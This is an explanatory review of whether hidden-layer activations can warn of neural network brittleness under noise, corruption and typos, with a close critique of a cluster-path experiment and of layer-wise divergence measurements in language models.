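# Hidden-layer representations as early warnings of neural network brittleness under input perturbation

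## Neural networks, perturbed inputs and the argument for an internal warning

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through layers of simple calculations. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern each calculation, until the network gives the right outputs for a large set of examples. Trained networks do well on inputs that resemble these examples, but often make mistakes when an image becomes slightly noisy or a sentence contains a typo. Such a disturbance may change the values in the layers between input and output even while the output stays the same, so researchers have asked whether these changes can warn of later failures.

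### One image, layer by layer

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) used a network small enough to follow step by step. It classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

The first hidden layer has 512 units, each with its own weight for every pixel. Given an image of a 7, each unit multiplies every pixel value by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero (a rule known as ReLU). This output is the unit's activation. The vector of all 512 activations is the image's hidden representation in that layer. The second hidden layer applies the same steps to these activations with 256 units,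 and the third applies them to the second layer's activations with 128 units.

A last set of weighted sums turns the 128 numbers into ten scores called logits, one for each digit. The part of the network after a given layer that turns its representation into an answer is the readout. For the third hidden layer the readout is a single linear map; for the first it also includes the two hidden layers that follow. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1, by the formula

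pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability, which is always the digit with the highest logit. On 1,000 test images this network got 97.9% right.

The logit margin and output confidence both measure how clear-cut a network's answer is. The logit margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and the runner-up. Output confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its answer. Suppose the logits are 6 for "7", 3 for "1", 2 for "9" and 0 for the other seven digits. The margin is 3 and the confidence is 92%. If noise lowers the logit for "7" to 4.5 and raises the one for "1" to 4, the margin shrinks to 0.5 and the confidence to 57%, but the answer is still "7". The two measures do not always move together. Both can also fall without changing the answer. For example, dividing every logit by 2 would halve the margin and lower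 the confidence, but the answer would stay the same. Engineers use this kind of rescaling to correct overconfident networks.

### Noise, corruption and worst-case change

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the right answer the same. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* that most research relies on human perception to decide which changes qualify, often without saying so. For example, a smudged 7 is still a 7 because people still read it as one.

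The simplest perturbation is random noise. Levene and Harris added a random number to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve whose width σ they set as a fraction of the pixel's normal spread. Their error score, based on the network's probabilities, stayed nearly flat under weak noise, then climbed steeply, and levelled off once noise dominated the image. The error's 95th percentile reached twice its clean value at a σ of about 0.15 when every pixel had noise, and at about 0.46 when a quarter of them did.

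Natural corruptions are the distortions that cameras, weather and file formats produce. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test from 15 of them, including motion blur, frost, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Corruption and random noise overlap, since their list includes the grainy noise of low light. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) covers six counterparts in text: typos, misreadings by scanning software, stray spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like errors and homophones.

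In a worst-case or adversarial perturbation, someone searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The length of that change is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for an input of d numbers, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case change to flip the answer, provided that the boundary is not too curved. For the 784 pixels of a digit, √d is 28. Random changes have to be longer because, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. An image can therefore be very close to a boundary and still withstand a good deal of random noise. It has much less protection against an attacker with some choice of direction. If the attacker can search freely within a random 1%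 of the dimensions of a large image, a change only about ten times the worst-case length is enough to flip the answer.

### Measuring brittleness

Brittleness is the tendency of a network's answers to go wrong under small perturbations. Training for better accuracy does not reliably remove it. Error on clean images fell from 43.5% with the image classifier AlexNet to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in how much corruption degraded performance relative to the clean level. Language models are also brittle. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and changes of spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, and Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about as much as models with public weights.

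Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average accuracy under corruption from worst-case accuracy under the most damaging small change, and both from prediction agreement, which is the share of perturbed inputs that get the same answer as their clean versions. Agreement is measured without labels, so a network that answers "3" to every image has perfect agreement but is right only about one time in ten. Accuracy and agreement still constrain each other. If a network is 90% accurate on clean images and agreement is 95%, its accuracy on the perturbed images must be between 85% and 95%, because only 5% of the answers changed, and those changes could have introduced errors or corrected them.

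Researchers often judge an alarm by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly picked positive case, such as a wrong answer, than to a randomly picked negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose an alarm gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three images that the network gets wrong, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two that it gets right. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this measure to test the simplest alarm, low output confidence.

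Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is the share of pairs that the two orderings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite order, so it runs from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, used it to compare rankings of 27 probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations and were trained to catch responses that fall into endless repetition. Ranking the probes by AUROC gave much the same order on a fresh set of responses as on the first (τ = 0.79). But AUROC for whole responses doesn't measure when an alarm fires, and the AUROC ranking agreed only weakly (τ = 0.33) with a ranking by how much of the text just before the repetition each probe flagged.

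### Why accuracy is a late and costly signal

Measuring a model's accuracy requires labels, which someone has to supply once the model is in use. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a hospital whose scanner settings differ from those used for the training images. The model may fail there without anyone noticing, because there are no expert annotations to check its output against. Automation can also remove the checks that used to produce labels. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, if software cleared normal X-rays without a radiologist, the usual audits, which compare reports with radiologists' readings, would no longer be available, and radiologists would have to re-read a random sample just to measure performance.

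Even when labels arrive, they may arrive late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats delay as the normal condition of deployed systems. It also covers the case where the chance that a prediction is checked depends on the prediction itself, so that the model influences the sample used to evaluate it. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an alarm set to fire when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5%. The alarm fires soon after the decline begins if labels are instant, but never fires within the simulated period if they are delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

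Instant, free labels would not solve the whole problem, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. In the invented example above, the margin fell from 3 to 0.5 and accuracy did not change. Over a large set of images, accuracy does decline gradually, because the images nearest to a boundary flip first. Those flips could serve as a warning about the remaining images, but each one is already a failure. Prediction agreement needs no labels, but it also misses a shrinking margin, and it requires the clean version of every input.

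Some methods estimate a network's accuracy on deployed inputs without needing labels for them. The basic method in Li and colleagues averages the network's output confidence over these inputs, so a mean of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, which makes this estimate too high, and the usual remedy is to correct the confidence values beforehand using labelled images from the original setting. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure only how many answers are wrong now.

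### The argument in four premises

The argument for monitoring hidden layers starts from these gaps. If a network's hidden layers respond to a perturbation before its output does, someone could raise an alarm in time to reject the input, call in a person or retrain the model. The argument fails if any of its four premises is false.

1. Hidden representations change measurably while answers still hold. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, state this claim on the basis of an experiment with noisy and rotated photographs of faces. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that everyday edits such as compression and blur shift the embeddings of six large image models, that is, the vectors that classifiers built on those models take as their input. A sceptic can reply that this is close to trivial, since activations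 vary continuously and an answer can only jump from one class to another, so a fine enough measurement will nearly always register something first.

2. The size or kind of the change separates inputs and models close to failure from those that are safe. Without this, an alarm would go off at every harmless disturbance. The premise has some support in averages: Liu and colleagues found that classification accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the embeddings of an image's perturbed versions spread further apart. What an alarm has to track, however, is fragility, meaning how little additional disturbance a representation can take before the answer read from it goes wrong, and displacement, the distance a representation has already moved from its clean position, is a different quantity. The main difficulty is redundancy, the same information carried by many units or directions, because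 it allows a large displacement to do no harm while a small one in an unlucky direction flips the answer.

3. The change can be measured in use, without labels or a clean copy of the input. In the laboratory researchers make the perturbation themselves and can always compare before and after. A camera in fog delivers only the foggy picture. One substitute is novelty, the distance between a representation and those that the training data produced, which requires only a stored record of the training data's activations. The objection is that an unfamiliar representation need not be a displaced or a fragile one, and that for many commercial models outsiders cannot read the activations at all, which is why the tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) had to stop at the models' answers.

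4. The internal change tells more than the output's own confidence. Confidence comes free with every answer, so an alarm that reads thousands of activations has to earn its extra cost. There is reason to think that it could. Softmax boils the whole computation down to a few probabilities, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* calls the top one a misleading proxy for confidence when taken alone, because wrong answers also receive high values. Yet the output probabilities can themselves worsen when accuracy does not, as in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), where the language model Gemma-3-27B-it lost less accuracy under heavy keyboard typos than under light ones while its negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, went up.

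## The cluster-path experiment: activations change while predictions hold

Kroeger and Bindschaedler directly tested the first premise, that hidden representations change measurably while predictions stay the same. They sorted each layer's activations into a few groups and, rather than comparing individual values, checked whether a perturbed image still fell into the same groups as its clean version.

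### From activations to a path

The method uses a trained network without changing it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler run training images through the network and record the activation vector at each chosen layer. The k-means algorithm then divides each layer's vectors into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so Kroeger and Bindschaedler run the algorithm from ten starting points. The method needs to store only the final centres, called centroids.

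A new input then passes through the network once. At each chosen layer, it takes the number of the nearest centroid, and the sequence of these numbers is its cluster path. For example, an image nearest to centroid 2 in the first layer, 5 in the second, 1 in the third and 3 in the fourth has the path 2→5→1→3. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so clusters 2 and 3 need not be close to each other, and cluster 2 in one layer is unrelated to cluster 2 in the next.

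İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) introduced cluster paths in *PathFinder* to explain how networks reach their decisions. In a network for MNIST digits, they found that four paths accounted for 97% of the zeros. The paths began in different clusters, one for each style of writing a zero, and met in a single cluster in the next layer.

Path agreement is the addition that turns this into a robustness test. For a clean path P and a perturbed path P′ over L layers,

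a(P, P′) = 1 − d(P, P′) / L,

where d is the Hamming distance, the number of layers in which the two cluster numbers differ. Suppose that noise changes the path 2→5→1→3 to 2→4→1→3. One of the four numbers differs, so the agreement is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The mean over many images is the path agreement of the whole set. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe representations with low agreement as fragile, but path agreement is a coarse measure of displacement. It registers whether a representation has crossed a border between clusters, and carries no information about how much more disturbance the answer can bear.

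### The hair-colour test

Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small convolutional network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing a hat. The network sorts the faces into five hair classes: bald, black, blond, brown and grey. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. The network has three such layers, each followed by max-pooling, which halves the width and height of the grids by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. The photographs are 64 by 64 pixels, so the final 64 grids, one per filter, are 8 by 8 and hold 4,096 numbers in total. Two ordinary layers of 128 and 64 units follow, and then five logits. The network correctly classified 86.3% of the validation images, which were held back from training, and 87.2% of a separate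 test set.

The clusters came from 10,000 training images. According to the appendix, there were five clusters in each of four layers: the 4,096 convolutional outputs, the 128 units, the 64 units and the five logits. That allows 5⁴ = 625 paths, but the images followed only 131. The 40 most common paths covered about 93% of the images.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler then perturbed 1,000 validation images, first with random noise of standard deviation σ. Up to σ = 0.10, path agreement was at least 97% and accuracy at least 99%. At σ = 0.25, path agreement was 90% and accuracy 93%. Between 0.25 and 0.50, about a third of the cluster assignments differed from the clean ones while accuracy stayed above 85%, which they interpreted as a sign of redundancy. From 0.50 on, path agreement was below 40% and accuracy fell to 73%. The abstract reports 96% agreement under noise without giving the noise level.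 Based on the detailed results, that level was probably between 0.10 and 0.25.

The second test rotated, shifted and rescaled the photographs in 26 combinations. These are some of the results, with the limits of each change:

| Change to the image | Path agreement | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Scaling by up to 5% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| Scaling by up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
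| Rotation, 5° | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Rotation, 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Rotation, 10°, and scaling by up to 10% | 87.2% | 93.7% |
| Shift by up to 2% of width and height | 91.5% | 95.8% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Shift by up to 5% and scaling by up to 10% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Shift by up to 5%, scaling by up to 10% and rotation, 10° | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that cluster paths indicate internal drift earlier and more sensitively than accuracy does. They recommend monitoring this drift to find brittleness well before accuracy drops in production.

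### What the accuracy figures measure

The first row of the table shows 100% accuracy on the first thousand validation images, which is impossible for a network that gets 86.3% of validation images right, unless someone removed its mistakes beforehand. The column most likely measures prediction agreement, or how often the network's answer matches its own answer to the clean image. The same must be true of the noise test, where "accuracy" of 99% under weak noise is also far above what the network achieves on clean photographs.

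If the network's prediction stayed the same for 92.0% of the images, and it classified 86.3% of the clean ones correctly, its accuracy on the perturbed images was between 78.3% and 94.3%. So the experiment doesn't show that accuracy held at 92%. But prediction agreement is arguably the better measure for early warning, because both columns then measure change from the same clean starting point.

### More sensitive, but hardly earlier

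Under noise, the two curves fall almost together at first. At σ = 0.25, 10% of the cluster assignments and 7% of the answers had changed. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the 7% figure is about 0.8 percentage points, so the small gap is probably real. The curves separate clearly only at stronger noise, by which time up to 15% of the answers had changed. An engineer who waited for a large drop in path agreement would have learned of the problem after many of the failures.

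The gap between cluster changes and answer changes is wider in the geometric test. With shifts of up to 5% and scaling of up to 10%, 22.0% of the cluster assignments changed but only 8.0% of the answers did. At least 64% of the cluster changes must therefore have happened in images that kept their answer. For every hundred images, 88 of the 400 cluster assignments changed, and the eight images with a new answer can account for at most 32 of those changes, four each, which leaves 56. The same calculation for noise at σ = 0.25 gives a minimum of only 30%.

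These figures support the first premise, but they give much weaker support to the second, that the change separates inputs close to failure from safe ones. In at least 64% of the cluster changes, the answer stayed the same. Those images may have been close to failing, so that a slightly larger shift would have produced a wrong answer, or they may have been safe. Averages over a thousand images cannot show which. That would take an image-by-image comparison, such as an AUROC for how well a changed path at one perturbation strength predicts a wrong answer at the next.

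The averages also do not show the internal change coming first. In all 26 geometric conditions, the share of changed cluster assignments was between 1.7 and 2.8 times the share of changed answers. The ratio was already about two under the mildest changes, where scaling by up to 5% altered 4.3% of the assignments and 2.1% of the answers. Some answers changed in every condition where the paths shifted noticeably. Path agreement therefore looks like a more sensitive measure of the same decline, but calling it an earlier one would require a definition of "earlier" that these results do not provide.

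One of the four clustered layers consists of the logits. Logits can move between clusters while the same one stays highest, which lowers path agreement without changing the answer. The logit margin might well reflect the same movement. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report no figures for separate layers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the hidden layers.

### Why a small shift matters most

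Kroeger and Bindschaedler write that a 10° rotation with maximum scaling lowers agreement to 78%, but their table lists this figure for shifts of up to 5% and scaling of up to 10%, without rotation. Maximum rotation and scaling without any shift give 87.2%. A shift of up to 5% alone gives 80.6%, and adding rotation and scaling lowers that only to 77.4%. So most of the drop comes from moving the picture by at most three pixels.

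The network's design may explain this. Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs*, studied networks that also had three convolutional layers, each with max-pooling, followed by fully connected layers. They shifted images of digits and small objects by up to ten pixels and compared the activations before and after. The shift was still visible in the output of the last convolutional layer, and the fully connected layers did more than the convolutional ones to cancel it. They had expected the opposite, since convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs.

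Pooling adds to the problem. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* that pooling groups the same values together after a shift only if the image moves by a multiple of the block size. After three rounds of pooling in the hair-colour network, that multiple is eight pixels, and the test shifts were smaller. The network then flattens its grids into one long vector, where each number represents a fixed position. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced the flattened stage of a larger network, VGG-16, with the average of each grid, the relative loss of performance under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05.

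The first clustered layer in the hair-colour test is such a flattened vector. It probably changes a lot when a face moves sideways, with later layers undoing most of the change. If all the cluster changes under the 5% shift had happened in this layer, about 78% of the images would have changed cluster there. That is an extreme case, but it shows how an average over four layers can hide large differences between them. A shift that later layers routinely correct is part of the network's normal processing and need not indicate a problem.

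### The partition-size objection

Path agreement also depends on how many clusters k-means uses in each layer. For example, a layer might have a single activation spread evenly between 0 and 1, in a network that predicts "dark" below 0.5 and "light" above it. Five clusters would divide that range at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If a perturbation raises every activation by 0.05, then 5% of the inputs cross the border between predictions, and 20% cross a border between clusters. Cluster agreement falls four times as fast as prediction agreement only because there are four times as many borders. Conversely, with one cluster per layer, path agreement is always 100%, even if every prediction changes.

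Speech software provides evidence that the number of clusters matters in practice. Many speech systems apply k-means to a network's hidden activations and represent speech as a sequence of cluster labels. Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, altered recordings without changing the words and counted the edits needed to turn the old label sequence into the new one, relative to sequence length. For background noise, the score rose from 29.7 with 50 clusters to 31.4 with 100, 33.3 with 200 and 36.5 with 500. For pitch changes, it rose from 44.3 to 58.9 over the same range. The network and recordings were the same for every number of clusters. The increase is much smaller than the one-dimensional example would suggest, since ten times as many clusters raised the noise score by less than a quarter. Still,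 a figure such as 78% has no fixed meaning unless the number of clusters is reported with it.

In its simplest form, this doesn't apply to the hair-colour test, because each layer had five clusters and the network had five classes. But k-means doesn't use the classes, so its clusters need not match them. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second program to predict the network's answer from the logit cluster alone, it was right only 71% of the time. The borders between clusters evidently run through the classes as well as between them.

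The paper's examples show what some of the borders separate. Two paths for grey hair, 2→1→2→4 and 1→1→2→4, differ only in the first layer. The first contains photographs of men and women with pink and yellow tints, and the second contains men in formal suits with dark grey hair. Two paths for blond hair also differ only in the first layer, one with warm, earthy backgrounds and the other with stark black or white ones. An image that crosses one of these borders loses a quarter of its path agreement, although the change may be in the background and unrelated to hair colour.

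The number of clusters is one of several influences on stability, and the choice of what to cluster can matter as much. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, removed the speaker's identity and the recording conditions from the activations before running k-means, and the resulting cluster assignments were more stable under slight noise than those of competing systems. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a larger set of codes makes stability harder to achieve, because a small disturbance near a border yields a completely different code. Even so, noise changed 10.2% of the codes assigned by its 8,192-code system, against 26.2% for the best comparable system, which has half as many codes to choose from. The StableToken system computes each code five times in parallel and settles every bit by majority vote,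 and its training rewards the five versions for agreeing when some of them receive noisy sound.

Song and colleagues also suggest why unstable codes can coexist with good answers. The usual training objective for such systems scores only the final transcript, so nothing in it keeps the intermediate codes stable, and training can produce solutions that are "functionally correct but representationally fragile". The hair-colour network was likewise scored only on its final output, the predicted hair colour.

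The significance of a border crossing also depends on whether the data form distinct groups. *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) concludes that sensitivity to small perturbations is inevitable only for data without a proper cluster structure, and that some common methods are stable when the clusters are well separated. The paper studies clustering that is rerun on perturbed data, whereas the centroids in a cluster path stay fixed, but similar reasoning applies. If few representations lie between two groups, few can cross from one to the other. Hair colour varies gradually from blond through brown to black, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler found photographs labelled as black-haired that looked just like the brown-haired ones on the same path, so many of the images may have been close to a border before they were perturbed.

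The gap in the geometric test may still be real. A convincing test would repeat the experiment with different numbers of clusters and report each layer separately. It could also divide the logits as finely as the hidden layers. If the logit clusters changed just as often under each perturbation, the hidden layers would have given no extra warning. İrsoy and Alpaydın advised using too many clusters rather than too few when explaining a network, and they used 100 and 20 for their own CelebA network. Following that advice for a stability score would tend to make the network look less stable.

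### What a path leaves out

There is better evidence that paths can reflect what a network relies on. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained another network to distinguish cats from dogs, with a red patch on most of the cats and a blue patch on most of the dogs. Its accuracy was 96.5% with these patches but 54% when their colours were random, so it had learned the patches rather than the animals. The paths reflected this, as 4,576 of the 4,578 images on one common path had a blue patch. In this case, a change of path would have signalled a change in the feature that decided the network's answer.

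For the hair-colour network, decision-alignment faithfulness measures how much of the answer a path retains. It is the share of images for which a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, can predict the network's answer from the path alone. With five clusters in every layer, faithfulness was 81%, and the three hidden layers alone gave 78%. Faithfulness rose to 88% with 10 logit clusters and to about 90% with 15, then levelled off. The often-quoted 90% therefore applies to finer paths than the five-cluster ones that the appendix describes for the robustness test. At 81%, the forest fails to predict the network's answer from the path for about one image in five, and an image can keep its path and still get a new answer.

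This is more likely when there are fewer clusters than classes. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also built paths for a large image model with 1,000 classes, using 20 clusters in each of three hidden layers and 100 for its output. On average, ten classes share each output cluster, so the model could confuse two similar animals without any change in the path. They did not repeat the perturbation test on this model, so the claim about early warning is based only on the small hair-colour network.

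Part of the loss comes from discarding distances. Suppose a representation lies 4.9 units from one centroid and 5.1 from another. A tiny shift can make the second centroid nearer and change the cluster number. Another representation might move much further, from 1 unit to 4.8 units from its centroid, and keep the same number. Path agreement counts the first shift as a complete change and the second as none. As Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge, inputs near a border may also share a path despite subtle differences. Measuring the distances directly avoids this problem, but the result is harder to interpret.

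The main practical limit of path agreement is that it needs the clean image, which is rarely available once a network is in use. It is therefore better suited to auditing a network beforehand. An engineer can take unlabelled photographs, apply the disturbances that the network is likely to encounter, and see which of them change the representations most. For the hair-colour network, processing 10,000 images took less than 20 seconds on a laptop, and clustering them took less than 30 seconds. But the same run also yields prediction agreement and the logit margin, so path agreement is useful in an audit only if it reveals something that they miss. An alarm for a network in use could instead check whether an input's path is rare among the training images.

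## How far a perturbation moves each layer, and which layers matter

Direct measures of displacement also detect movement within a cluster, which path agreement misses, and researchers can follow them from layer to layer. Two common measures are cosine divergence, which works for a single input, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs a set of inputs. Both require the clean version of every input.

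### Measuring displacement

Cosine divergence is one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean vector h and the perturbed vector h′:

D(h, h′) = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

Here h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching activations, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The divergence is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose a layer with two units has activations (3, 4) for a clean image and (4, 3) for a noisy one. The cosine is 24/25, so the divergence is 0.04.

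Vector length has no effect on this measure. If the noisy image had produced (6, 8), the divergence would be 0, even though the vector would be twice as long. A large activation that is the same for both images can also make the divergence much smaller. With a third unit at 100 for both, the move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a divergence of only 0.0001. Divergences from different layers or different models are therefore not on a common scale.

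A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds one vector per token. A typo can change the number of tokens, and then the clean and perturbed vectors no longer pair up. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) takes the usual approach of averaging all the token vectors into one vector per prompt. But if a typo changes the vector of only one token in a hundred, the average moves only a hundredth as far as that token's vector did.

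Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing whole sets of representations. Let X hold the clean activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y hold the perturbed ones. After subtracting the mean from each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from a more intuitive procedure: work out how similar every pair of inputs is in the clean set, do the same in the perturbed set, and compare the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to a constant factor and 0 if they have nothing in common, so it falls as displacement grows.

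CKA stays the same if all the vectors rotate together or grow by the same factor. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property to compare separately trained networks, whose units come in no common order. It is a drawback for studying perturbations, because the later layers have fixed weights, and rotating their input could change every answer. CKA also subtracts the column means, so if fog shifted the representation of every image by the same vector, CKA would still be 1, however many answers changed.

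CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which the representations vary most. In an artificial example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the largest of these directions lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) instead removed the smallest directions first, from the last layer of the language model BERT. CKA did not detect a difference until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer's representations had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). A low CKA does not prove damage either. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers have altered the representations in several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with little effect on the networks' behavior.

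### Disturbance that fades and disturbance that builds up

Early layer-by-layer studies mostly used adversarial images. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) examined two classifiers of small photographs. At each layer, they placed the clean and attacked images on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar vectors close together. They counted an image as stable if its clean version was closer to its attacked version than to any clean image of another class. Nearly all images were stable in the first layers and almost none in the last. In one of the networks, the share of stable images fell sharply at an early layer and returned to nearly 100% a few layers later, before the final drop.

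*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that clean and adversarial representations are dissimilar in ordinary networks but remain similar in networks trained on adversarial examples. However, these studies are biased toward finding separation. The attacks on the two classifiers lowered accuracy to almost zero, so the representations had to separate somewhere before the output. The studies don't show whether a harmless perturbation fades or grows as it passes through a network.

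In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues measured how far ordinary text errors move each layer. They tested five language models with 3.8 to 9 billion weights on school-level maths problems from GSM8K, with and without errors. Typos and scanning errors affected 5% of the characters. Stray spaces, swapped capitals and speech-like errors affected 10%, and homophones replaced 20% of the words. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors and computed the cosine divergence between the clean and perturbed versions, which they call layer-wise representation divergence.

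Each model's summary measure is its recovery rate, which is the percentage of the divergence at layer 0 (where tokens first become vectors) that has disappeared by the last layer. For example, if divergence falls from 0.10 at layer 0 to 0.06 at the last layer, the recovery rate is 40%.

| Perturbation | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
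| Scanning errors | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Stray spaces | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Swapped capitals | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech-like errors | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Homophones | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the disturbance is large at first, and later layers reduce it by between a fifth and three fifths. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it starts small and grows towards the output.

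Homophones look like an exception in the second group partly because the recovery rate compares only the two ends of the network. For Llama-3 with homophones, the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers is 3.25 times that in the shallowest third, so the disturbance builds up there too. Both figures can be right if divergence is high at layer 0, drops immediately and then climbs again. The formula for the recovery rate should give negative numbers whenever divergence ends higher than it began. None of the published rates is negative, so Labiosa and colleagues probably counted such cases as zero.

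The build-up is stronger in larger models of the same family. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of deep to shallow divergence rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion weights to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion, and it rose with model size for each of the six perturbations. In the Llama family it rose from 2.08 at 1 billion weights to 5.29 at 8 billion, although the smaller model has so few layers that dividing them into thirds is crude. These ratios don't show that larger models are more brittle, or even that their activations move further, because a ratio also rises if the shallow layers move less.

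The shape of the curve hardly depends on the task. For Phi-3.5 and Mistral, Labiosa and colleagues found nearly the same curve with maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and reasoning puzzles. The curve is therefore useful for describing a model, but it can't serve as an alarm for individual inputs because they all share it.

### Does a larger displacement predict failure?

Labiosa and colleagues tested a version of the second premise, that the change separates inputs close to failure from safe ones. They compared the problems a model got wrong after the perturbation with those it still got right, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average divergences divided by the typical spread within a group. A d of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart.

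On Phi-3.5, d was close to zero up to layer 14 for most perturbations. The groups began to separate at layers 20 to 27, and d peaked in the last few layers at about 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.9 for homophones. The other four models also showed the clearest separation in their deep layers. If the divergences in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66, and a d of 0.9 corresponds to 0.74. An alarm with these AUROCs would be better than guessing, but it would miss many failures or go off at many harmless inputs. Labiosa and colleagues describe final-layer divergence as a weak predictor of failure.

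This result weakens the case for an early internal signal. Phi-3.5 absorbs a large initial disturbance, and its size in those early layers barely predicts whether the answer will change. Displacement becomes somewhat predictive only near the output, where the model's confidence is almost available.

But d here measures only how far the averaged vector turned. In the middle layers, the direction of the change or the individual tokens may still contain information about failure. These layers are worth checking because Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that layers around the middle of a language model often gave better features for classifying and grouping texts than the last layer did.

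Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, ran a similar test with a different measure. They took 677 GSM8K problems and either swapped the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They then applied the logit lens to the original and altered versions of each problem. This method feeds each layer's hidden state straight into the model's final readout to see what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

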